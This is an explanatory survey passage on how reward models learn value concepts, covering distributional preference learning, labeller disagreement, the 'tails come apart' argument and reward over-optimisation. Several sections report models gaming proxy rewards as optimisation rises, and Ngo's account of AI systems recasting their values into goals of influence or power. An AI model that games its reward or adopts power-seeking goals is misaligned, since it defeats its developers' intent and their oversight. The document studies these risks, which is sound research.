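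Preference learning ranks options by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently. This is unlikely to hold when labellers have different clusters in mind. In the first set, for example, x's benefit varies from 0 to 10 between the groups, while z's varies only from 0 to 1.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and calculates

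chance that a labeller prefers a to b = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If a's mean is 1 higher than b's and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76% will choose a. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts only 59%. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

In an artificial test, the options lay on a line from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equalled its position. From 0.8 upwards, hidden context made an option worth either twice its position or nothing, with equal probability. An option at 0.9 therefore had an average value of 0.9, but its Borda count was only 0.5, the same as an option at 0.4. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count. The distributional model gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread, which correctly marked them as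 the ones that hidden context affected.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used HH-RLHF, a set of choices between chatbot responses that Anthropic had collected. Some labellers had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the models were not given the criterion behind each choice. The researchers measured the effect of hidden context with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means rather than from the spread around each mean.

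| Choices used in training | r², bell curves | r², fixed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two kinds of choice lowered r² in both versions. But r² was 0.53 for mixed choices in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, so a developer could not tell from a single r² whether labellers had followed different standards.

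The spread in predicted scores can also make a system more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the low end of each response's predicted scores, the models trained on mixed choices picked harmful responses less often. Their accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by at most two percentage points.

A wide spread may arise because labellers have different clusters in mind or because they all find the response hard to judge, and the spread alone does not show which. It also has no fixed unit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. It also leaves r² unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per response, recording whether it clears a low and a high standard of quality, are enough to fix the scale. For example,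 if 84% of judgements put a response above the low standard and 16% put it above the high one, its mean lies halfway between the standards and its standard deviation is half the distance between them.

### Scores with several peaks

A bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent the scores of a response that half the labellers love and half dislike. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) let the distribution of predicted scores take any shape. Their model works like an image generator, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, but it produces a score instead of a picture. A language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers that guides this process. Repeating the process 32 times with fresh noise produces 32 scores, which may fall into separate groups.

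Wang and colleagues trained one version on 569,000 examples with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. It averaged 66.2 on standard tests of reward models, compared with 62.3 for a model that learned single scores from the same data and 64.1 for one that predicted a fixed set of percentiles. Part of the gain may come from the language model they used, which they took from an existing reward model that already averaged 64.3 with ordinary single scores.

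They also compared the predicted scores with several people's ratings of each response's helpfulness, from 0 to 4. For 43% of responses, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least 2 points, and for 28% the ratings formed separate clusters. The model's scores formed separate groups for 63% of the responses that had both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by no more than 1 point. Separate groups in the model's scores are therefore only a weak sign that people are divided about a particular response.

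A second version learned from 273,000 choices, with no ratings. For each choice, Wang and colleagues gave the winner a target score of 0.5 and the loser −0.5, so a response that won some comparisons and lost others would have two different targets. This version's peaks would be harder to interpret, because a response could have two targets even if one undecided person had made all the choices.

### Sorting judgements by their reasons

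A model might do better if it were given people's reasons for their choices. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, sort judgements into value groups according to the reasons attached to them. Because they group judgements rather than people, the same person can judge by care in one case and by autonomy in another. In one of their examples, a judgement based on care supports waking up a boyfriend who sleeps too long, while one based on autonomy opposes it.

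The method turns each reason into a list of numbers and clusters the lists. The model also learns a list of numbers for each cluster and adds it to its representation of the case before predicting a verdict. A term in the training penalty keeps the average prediction for each cluster close to that cluster's actual verdicts. This method works much like the cluster labels that made small networks more robust, except that the clusters come from the reasons.

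On judgements about moral duties, Parappan and Henao's model ranked a supporting verdict above an opposing one 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing and 69% for a model trained only on majority verdicts. When they assigned judgements to groups at random, the figure fell to 62%, so the content of the groups matters. But the model is also given the group when it makes a prediction, and the groups were formed by clustering reasons, which can give away the verdict. On HH-RLHF, where they used seven ready-made value categories instead, accuracy rose less, from 61% with majority labels to 64%.

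Parappan and Henao also report that sorting the duty judgements into three groups removed 85% of the disagreement about each case. Some of this reduction is automatic. The full data set has only about seven judgements per case, so a group will often contain just one judgement about a case, and so no disagreement. The same problem affects their results for 60 raters who judged whether conversations were safe. Grouping the raters by gender removed 2% of the disagreement, and adding ethnicity, age, country and education raised this to 51%. But these five attributes allow 120 combinations, twice the number of raters.

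### Disagreement or different attention?

Suppose two labellers choose different responses to the poet. They may disagree about whether candour or kindness matters more. Or they may agree about values, but one was checking the criticism for accuracy while the other was checking its tone, and each would accept the other's point. The recorded choices look the same in both cases. If the labellers were attending to different clusters, a developer can ask them to consider both, then train the model on the standard they share. If they disagree about values, someone has to decide whose judgement the model should follow, or let users choose.

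Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what different kinds of evidence can reveal. Suppose the labellers' choices split evenly between two responses. The table shows how often two answers would differ under each of four explanations for this split.

| Explanation | Two different people | The same person, asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is undecided | 50% | 50% |
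| Everyone would say "neither" but has to pick one | 50% | 50% |
| Two groups have different values | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups share values but attend to different clusters | 50% | 0% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates measures stable differences between people, provided each person judges afresh the second time. Someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it will seem more certain than they are. Letting people answer "neither" separates the first two explanations. But neither this option nor the gap between the rates separates the last two, because a stable difference may come from someone's values or from how they interpret the task. A labeller whose attention shifts from day to day would also look undecided.

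Labellers' reasons can help here. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had three people describe what was toxic about Reddit comments, then review their differences. One commenter doubted that an earthquake in Turkey was God's punishment for abandoning secularism, but hoped that Turks would believe it was. One annotator had recorded this as a claim that Muslim Turks were suffering harm, and another as a claim that President Erdoğan had behaved badly. They accepted that both descriptions were correct. Before the review, the annotators had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question.

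Most of the remaining differences came from different but defensible readings of a comment. The review covered only 47 comments, all of which the annotators had already agreed were toxic. It therefore shows that people can reach the same verdict while focusing on different things, but it doesn't show how often such differences in focus lead to opposite verdicts.

Asking labellers to pick a reason from a short list may not be enough to explain why they disagree. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), labellers marked each choice with a reason, such as "more helpful" or "less harmful". The link between their reasons and how often they agreed fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Labellers may pick a reason after they have decided. The instructions can also cause disagreement. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) lists vague and overlapping criteria as sources of disagreement,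 alongside legitimate differences of view.

A more direct test would be to have both labellers rate each response to the poet for candour and for kindness, and then choose again. If their ratings are similar and they now make the same choice, they were probably attending to different clusters before. If their ratings are similar but they still choose differently, they probably weigh candour and kindness differently. If one rates the blunt response as kind and the other as cruel, they disagree about what kindness is, and "kind" needs the same investigation as "good".

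## What scores highest under a learned value concept?

Two people can mean slightly different things by "kind" and still agree about almost every ordinary act. Such differences matter more when someone searches for the kindest possible reply or the happiest possible life. Training a language model to get high scores from a reward model is a search of this sort.

### Which country is the happiest?

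*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Scott Alexander, 2018) begins with research on happiness, where the results depend on which question researchers ask. The examples in the table come from Scientific American's *Finland Is the Happiest Country in the World, and Finns Aren't Happy about It*.

| What researchers ask about | Countries at or near the top | Finland's position |
|---|---|---|
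| How people rate their lives, from 0 to 10 | Finland and the other Nordic countries | First |
| How much positive emotion people feel | Paraguay, Guatemala, Costa Rica | Far from the top |
| Whether life has an important purpose or meaning | Togo, Senegal | Far behind |

The measures are somewhat related. Costa Rica now does well on life ratings too, coming fourth in the 2026 World Happiness Report (Scientific American, *The world's happiest countries report calls attention to youth well-being*, 2026). But when Sherwood News compared an earlier edition of the report with a Gallup survey of emotions, no country was in the top ten of both.

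Alexander thinks "happiness" covers several things that usually go together, and that speakers ignore the differences among them. He does not conclude that happiness is unreal, since everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. He imagines a child whose parents call the millionaire happy and the prisoner sad. After enough examples like these, she can use the word, but they don't show whether it means satisfaction or positive emotion.

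Suppose two children learn from the same examples, but one gives satisfaction twice as much weight as emotion, and the other does the reverse. The ratings are made up.

| Person | Satisfaction | Positive emotion | First child's score | Second child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millionaire | 9 | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| Prisoner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Finn | 8 | 5 | 21 | 18 |
| Costa Rican | 6 | 8 | 20 | 22 |

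The children agree about the millionaire and the prisoner but disagree about whether the Finn or the Costa Rican is happier. Alexander guesses that which meaning each child learns depends on chance differences in how they started. Similarly, the image networks learned different features of a car from the same pictures.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a choice of this kind. In the examples, a user might always prefer formally worded options that avoided harm to informally worded ones that promoted justice. The models then had to choose between a formally worded option that promoted justice and an informally worded one that avoided harm. The examples fitted a preference for avoiding harm and a preference for formal wording equally well, but the nine models usually followed the wording, and followed the value only 30% of the time on average.

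### How far apart do the tails come?

Alexander took his title from *Why the tails come apart* (Gregory Lewis, 2014), which explains why the tallest people are not the best basketball players, although height helps. In Lewis's simplest example, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. Ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are 3 above. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Most of the ten will be close to average in conscientiousness, so their totals will be around 4. But about 11 of the 500 should be at least 2 above, for totals of 5 or more. The richest person will probably come from the larger group.

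The size of the gap depends on the correlation between the two measures. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is r, cases that are t standard deviations above average on one will be, on average, r × t standard deviations above average on the other. (Lewis calls this multiplier R², but it is r.) Among 10,000 cases, the highest score is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above average. If r is 0.9, that case should be about 3.5 standard deviations above average on the other measure, and two or three cases would normally score higher on that measure. If r is 0.5, it should be about 1.9 above average, and roughly 270 cases would score higher.

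In either case, the winner on one measure is still well above average on the other. Some of Alexander's readers said his point was just regression to the mean, the tendency of cases that are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on a related one. That fairly describes Lewis's argument, but Alexander doubts that it covers morality. A utilitarian who cared only about pleasure might want to turn all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue that feels euphoria. A religious believer would consider this an abomination rather than the second-best outcome.

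Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger traveling between those stations can take any of them. Beyond West Oakland, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Likewise, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong under nearly all moral systems, but the systems differ completely on what someone with unlimited power should do.

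The bell-curve calculation applies to choosing among cases that already exist. Someone who can create new cases can produce one with a huge amount of one ingredient of happiness and none of the others, even if the ingredients have always occurred together.

### Must there be a right answer?

Alexander concludes that any moral rule, followed far enough, will conflict with much of what people mean by morality. One reader replied that he must have a real moral system, since otherwise the strange outcomes would not disgust him. Another answered that people can have strong immediate reactions without a system that ranks the outcomes. Alexander himself says he wants to follow all the rules at once, so he finds any outcome that follows one rule to the end repugnant because it departs from the others.

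He accepts that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think ethics depends on our conception of it. An ethical naturalist, who takes goodness to be a natural property that people can investigate, can do what is actually ethical. On Boyd's account, for example, research into human needs could show that one person's idea of goodness was more accurate than another's.

This reply explains what would make an answer correct, but not how a learner could find it. Laskowski notes that philosophers have traditionally traced moral knowledge to reflection on cases and principles, and discusses whether anyone could know a complete moral theory this way. If our firm judgements all concern ordinary cases, they will fit several theories equally well. Boyd's view faces a further difficulty, because the mechanisms that hold human goods together in moderation may not work in a world with an extreme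 amount of one good. Boyd allows that some borderline cases have no definite answer, so a moral realist of his kind might find that some extreme questions have none either.

Another reader refuses to answer questions about extreme cases and recommends keeping the world within the range where our moral judgements work. This is sensible when it is possible, but new technology keeps creating cases outside that range, as ventilators did for the word "death", and a program that searches for high scores will leave the range unless someone limits the search.

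### Three ways to combine the clusters

A learner may know every cluster under a word and still not know which case is best. Suppose an act can be kind by comforting someone, giving practical help or offering honest advice, and we score it separately on each. The example and its scores are invented for illustration. The table compares three rules for combining the scores: take the highest, add them up, or take the lowest.

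| Act | Comfort, help, advice | Best cluster | Sum | Weakest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of reassurance | (10, 0, 0) | **10** | 10 | 0 |
| Reassurance and help with paperwork | (7, 6, 0) | 7 | **13** | 0 |
| A good amount of each | (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 12 | **4** |
| A little of each | (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| One slightly useful piece of advice | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule ranks a different act highest, although all three put (3, 3, 3) above (0, 0, 1). The rules agree whenever one act scores higher than another in every cluster, so a learner cannot use such comparisons to tell which rule is right.

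If the clusters varied independently, one of two random acts would score higher in all three only a quarter of the time. The rules would often rank the acts differently, and a learner who heard which act people considered kinder could soon tell the rules apart. If the clusters usually rise and fall together, as Boyd thinks human goods do, comparisons that distinguish the rules are much rarer, and people learn less from ordinary life about how to trade one good against another.

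Yes-or-no labels help even less, because labeling two acts kind does not show which is kinder. Cluster labels can teach a learner that reassurance is a form of comfort, but not whether a lot of comfort makes up for a lack of honest advice.

A teacher who knew about the three rules could distinguish them with two comparisons. Someone who prefers (10, 0, 0) to (7, 6, 0) is using the best cluster. Someone who prefers (4, 4, 4) to (7, 6, 0) is using the weakest. Someone who prefers (7, 6, 0) both times is using the sum. But there are many other rules, and distinguishing each one may require another comparison. For example, a rule that adds the weakest score to the sum also puts (4, 4, 4) first in the table, but it ranks (9, 9, 3) above (4, 4, 4), and the weakest-cluster rule ranks it below.

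One of Alexander's readers proposed a cautious way to act without knowing the right rule. The agent keeps a set of rules that roughly agree about ordinary cases, finds each option's lowest score under any of them, and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. If each rule counts just one cluster, this is the weakest-cluster rule. It rejects anything that is terrible by one of the standards, but its choice depends on the units. For example, (4, 4, 4) beats (6, 6, 3), but if someone doubles the scores for advice, which come third, the options become (4, 4, 8) and (6, 6, 6), and the second one wins. The reader suggested adjusting the scales until the rules roughly agree about ordinary cases, but more than one set of scales may do that.

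### A winner that belongs to no cluster

A learner that has averaged its clusters, as small networks do in feature averaging, does not have separate scores to combine. Suppose a word covers five clusters whose centres, u₁ to u₅, have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The learned concept is their average, w = (u₁ + … + u₅)/5, and a case x gets the score w · x. Making a case twice as long doubles its score, so the comparison is fair only between cases of equal length. Another original calculation shows which case of length 1 scores highest:

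1. A typical member lies at one of the centres, say u₁. Its score is w · u₁ = 1/5 = 0.2.
2. The highest score goes to the case that points the same way as w. This is the equal blend of the centres, (u₁ + … + u₅)/√5.
3. Each of the five centres contributes 1/5 × 1/√5 to the blend's score, so the total is 1/√5, or about 0.45. That is √5, or 2.24, times the score of a typical member.
4. The blend's cosine with each centre is also 1/√5, or 0.45, which is an angle of 63 degrees.

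The top scorer is therefore equally far from all five clusters and belongs to none of them. With k clusters, it scores √k times as high as a typical member and has a cosine of 1/√k with each centre.

| Clusters under the word | Blend's score compared with a typical member's | Blend's cosine with each centre | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 | 45° |
| 5 | 2.24 times | 0.45 | 63° |
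| 10 | 3.16 times | 0.32 | 72° |
| 100 | 10 times | 0.10 | 84° |

When a word covers more clusters, the blend scores higher and is less like any real member. A learner that had a detector for each cluster and used the strongest response would give u₁ a score of 1 and the blend only 0.45, so a search for the highest score would find a real member.

The effect is weaker if the clusters have something in common. If every pair of centres has a cosine of c, the blend scores √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)) times as high as a typical member. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.26 among the directions for six moral foundations. If six centres had that cosine, the blend would score 1.6 times as high as a typical member and have a cosine of 0.62 with each centre. This is only a rough guide, because those directions came from probes rather than cluster centres.

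Whether the blend is a mistake depends on the word. A friend who offers some comfort, some help and some honest advice may well be kinder than one who offers only comfort, and two of the three rules rank (4, 4, 4) above (10, 0, 0). But demolishing the hotel that its owner sold at a loss is not harmful just because it has a trace of each kind of harm. An averaged concept treats "kind" and "harmful" the same way, and it would be right about "kind" only if people value the combination.

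### The best and worst answers in a whole vocabulary

Nobody can check every reply that a reward model might score, but researchers can check every reply that is one token long. A token is a word or a piece of text such as part of a word. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten leading reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model.

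Two models from one developer gave quite different results. The first, built on Google's Gemma, gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The second, built on Meta's Llama, scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama model. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

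To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. The data covered 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 people. The models scored the same items, of which there were more than 7,000, as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

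Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they put every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The average tau was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking and 0.55 between two models. If there were no ties, a model would agree with the human ranking on about 65% of pairs and with another model on about 78%.

| Item | Human rank (rounded) | Average rank across models (rounded) |
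|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Five of the models put "Unconditional love" first. Others chose "Compassion", "Imagination", "Sports bra" and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

Much of this fits Lewis's mild version of the argument. A rank of 320 puts "Universe" in the top 5%, so the models rate people's favourite highly without putting it first. But "Black people" falls from the top 3% to near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that developers' examples of unsafe replies mention such groups unusually often, so the models learn to score the words themselves lower. If so, the models have learned the wrong feature, which is a worse problem than weighting the right ones slightly differently.

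The average tau was only 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest. Two rankings usually agree less about items that are all close together, so this does not show that models have special trouble with the best items. The comparison between models and people is also rough, because the website's visitors chose to take part, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question.

The researchers also used an automatic search to find longer answers with high scores. For "What is the best thing ever?", one of the top results mentioned authentic love and ended, "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The answer combines signs of a warm reply but makes little sense. An averaged concept would give such a mixture a high score, although this one example isn't enough to show that averaging was the cause.

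Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models underlying the reward models. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with communion (relationships with others) and agency (individual achievement). The ten top-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma reward models, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 in the Llama reward models. The original Gemma and Llama models differed in the same way before preference training.

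They then trained new reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical choices and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but never closed with 77,000 choices. They estimate that offsetting the difference between these two takes about 100,000 choices or more. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. These results resemble Alexander's story of the child, since learners with the same examples but different starting points came to favour different answers. A word with many clusters may need even more examples.

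### Turning several values into one

A learner whose clusters conflict might look for a single idea behind them. *Value systematization* (Richard Ngo, 2023) defines this process as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to care mainly about increasing welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. Ngo compares this to general relativity, which includes Newton's mechanics as a special case. Scientists balance simplicity against fit to the data, while an agent revising its values balances it against keeping the values and goals it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

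Ngo thinks this is the most plausible way for AI systems to acquire dangerous goals. A system that values emotional connections with people and also values appearing trustworthy might recast both as gaining influence over people. One that values curiosity and access to more tools might recast both as gaining power over the world. A system can also arrive at a benign goal, such as when it recasts human morality and cooperation with other AI systems as benevolence towards others.

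A made-up calculation shows when favoring simplicity would make a learner drop one of a word's clusters. Suppose 100 harms consist of 80 injuries, 15 humiliations and 5 unfair losses. The learner tries to minimize its total penalty, which is 1 point for each harm it misses plus a fixed number of points for each separate value it keeps.

| What the learner keeps | Harms missed | Total cost at 10 points per value | Total cost at 4 points per value |
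|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| Injury and humiliation | 5 | 25 | 13 |
| Injury only | 20 | 30 | 24 |

With a penalty of 4 points per value, the learner keeps all three clusters. At 10 points, it drops unfair losses, because recognising them adds more penalty points than missing them. Suppose a broader value is also available, such as leaving someone worse off, which carries one and a half times the penalty of an ordinary value and misses 3 harms. Its total penalty is 9 points at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one, less than the alternatives in both cases. But if all 3 missed harms are unfair losses, the learner still misses most of that cluster.

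Ngo describes a related process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. If an agent has merged all but one of its values, the remaining one may look disproportionately complex, and training might remove it. If the values are the clusters covered by a single value word, the one left unmerged would probably be the cluster least like the others.

The commenter Thane Ruthenis asks why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would ever replace them with W, when it could use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against the original values. Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to check against. Someone with rules against lying and against causing pain may have no way to decide what to do when the rules conflict, or even what counts as lying. Adopting a broader value settles these questions, which changes what the original rules mean.

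Another commenter, Wei Dai, asks why the agent should not just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do. This works for many everyday choices, but it can fail when preferences are circular. *Incoherent Values?* gives the example of an agent that prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+. This agent has no best option among the three, so it could search for one for ever. The study's tests suggest that language models' values are not yet fully coherent.

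Systematizing a concept can repair it if the new idea explains the old clusters rather than just replacing them with the largest one. By finding what acids have in common, chemists kept the familiar cases, explained why sourness and the other signs went together, and gained a way to settle doubtful cases. But if mineralogists had simplified "jade" by deciding that only jadeite counted, they would have excluded half of what the word covered.

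Ordinary cases may not show which of these has happened. In one of Ngo's examples, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Before and after the change, the person would say that most lies are wrong, so the loss appears only when a lie would do some good. One commenter therefore calls utilitarianism an "attempted" systematization, which gives up too many existing values for simplicity. Utilitarians could answer that some of those values were mistakes, and the theory's simplicity cannot settle who is right.

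Researchers disagree about how far language models already do this. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that larger models must compress diverse human views into one consistent outlook, because a model can store only about 3.64 bits per parameter. Limited storage is a reason to expect compression, but not necessarily into a single outlook. A model will better predict the writing of both a utilitarian and a priest if it keeps their views apart. In *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*, Tim Hua says that drifting values are not yet a real problem, but that researchers could already begin to measure how models reflect on their values.

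*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs in which six models rewrote themselves. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and no model developed a value directed at deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm. This is some evidence against Ngo's worry for these models, at least if their stated values indicate what they would do. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not name safety as a value in any of its nine runs, and the Claude models treated it as an operating rule instead. The rule may produce the same behaviour in ordinary cases, but it is harder to predict what a model would do if one of its stated values gave it a reason to break the rule.

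## How much optimisation can a learned value concept bear?

Suppose a reward model has learned a concept of kindness that includes comfort and practical help but not honest advice. It may still score ordinary replies accurately, because comforting and helpful replies are usually honest too. If a developer trains a chatbot to maximise that score, the learned concept becomes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people value. Training can push the score so high that the replies become less kind, which researchers call over-optimisation.

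### Leaving out part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of each attribute is better, but they compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as far as possible. We can apply this to a value word by treating each cluster as an attribute, and the clusters that a learner missed as the attributes left out of the proxy.

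In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the space on the page. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as a proxy for true utility.

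As an invented example, suppose the attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7) and none can fall below zero. The squares already add up to 100, so the robot can raise revenue and engagement only by lowering diversity or well-being. The table shows one route it could take.

| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 each | 7.0 each | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 each | 6.4 each | 6.0 | 18.8 |
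| 5.0 each | 5.0 each | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 each | 3.7 each | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 each | 1.0 each | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 each | 0.0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises to 20, its maximum, and then falls below its starting level. The last step raises the proxy by only about 0.14 and lowers true utility by about 1.86. The early improvement is not guaranteed. A robot that first cut diversity and well-being to zero would reduce true utility to 2 before reaching the same final state.

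Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. This is true however much people value the attribute, because the proxy does not depend on it.

The size of the loss depends partly on how much the proxy leaves out. In this example, maximising the sum of k of the four attributes gives a final true utility of 10√k, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three. A proxy that omitted only one attribute would therefore leave the designers better off than at the start, although the omitted attribute would fall to zero.

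### When the loss has no limit

The floor of zero limits the damage in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found the exact condition under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and are at least that good, ignoring the floors, must be compact. In their model, this just means that the set does not stretch to infinity in any direction.

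If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually leave utility at or below any chosen level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy in a way that keeps bringing utility back up to some fixed level.

Suppose comfort and honesty trade off one for one, and the proxy counts only comfort. If people always value a point of comfort and a point of honesty equally, moving a million points from honesty to comfort makes no difference to them. The set of equally good states is therefore unbounded, and the condition fails.

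Now suppose the first extra point of comfort adds 0.5 and each further point adds half as much as the one before. The first lost point of honesty subtracts 1, and each further point subtracts twice as much as the one before. Moving ten points from honesty to comfort gains just under 1 and loses 1,023. Moving twenty loses more than a million. The condition holds here, and the loss keeps growing as long as honesty can fall.

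The second case is more realistic in one respect, since people usually care more about losing their last bit of something than about gaining more of what they already have. But a single reply can only be so dishonest, which limits the damage its dishonesty can do. The theorem does not give this limit for any real attribute.

### If the clusters support one another

The theorems assume that lowering one attribute always makes room for more of another. Boyd holds that human goods such as friendship and health tend to sustain one another. If people who lose their health also tend to lose touch with their friends, a robot that maximises friendship has a reason to protect health, even if its proxy omits health.

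We can add this kind of support to the website example. Suppose revenue cannot exceed three times diversity, and engagement cannot exceed three times well-being, because bored or unhappy users leave. The robot would then stop at about (6.7, 6.7, 2.2, 2.2), where true utility is 17.9 instead of 14.1. If revenue could not exceed diversity at all, and engagement could not exceed well-being, it would stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. A learner that has missed a cluster may therefore do little harm if the clusters it has learned depend on the missing one.

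This protection may fail under strong optimisation, since Boyd expects goods to support one another only when pursued in moderation. A robot may also find a substitute for the support that one good gives another. For example, if a website can keep unhappy users online, their well-being no longer limits its revenue. A learner's examples may show that two clusters usually occur together without showing whether one depends on the other.

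### Over-optimisation in language models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model's replies against the smaller ones. As optimisation increased, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and eventually fell.

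They measured optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero if training leaves the probabilities of a model's replies unchanged and grows as they move away from their original values. Choosing the highest-scoring of n replies counts as a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 replies and 8.0 for 8,192.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

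√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K reaches about ln M, further optimisation cannot be relied on to help. Doubling the comparisons raises this limit by only about 0.7. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by about 40%.

The experimental results fitted this pattern well, although for the smallest proxy the researchers could not tell growth with √ln M from growth with ln M. All the labels came from one model that applied one standard, so the experiments did not test what happens when a learner misses a cluster. Extra comparisons would help such a learner only if some involved the missing cluster.

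The rise and fall also appears when developers use a rubric, a list of criteria for each request. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to satisfy medical rubrics, with a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

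Accuracy sometimes declines very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on legal reasoning fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 on 84 test cases, while its proxy reward rose. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 cases was 43 percentage points lower than before training. Its answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average.

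As optimisation against an imperfect proxy increases, the true score can rise and then fall, but other patterns are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same amount to every reply's true score. This proxy ranks replies perfectly, so choosing the reply with the highest proxy score does no harm. With other proxies, the true score can fall immediately, or fall and then rise.

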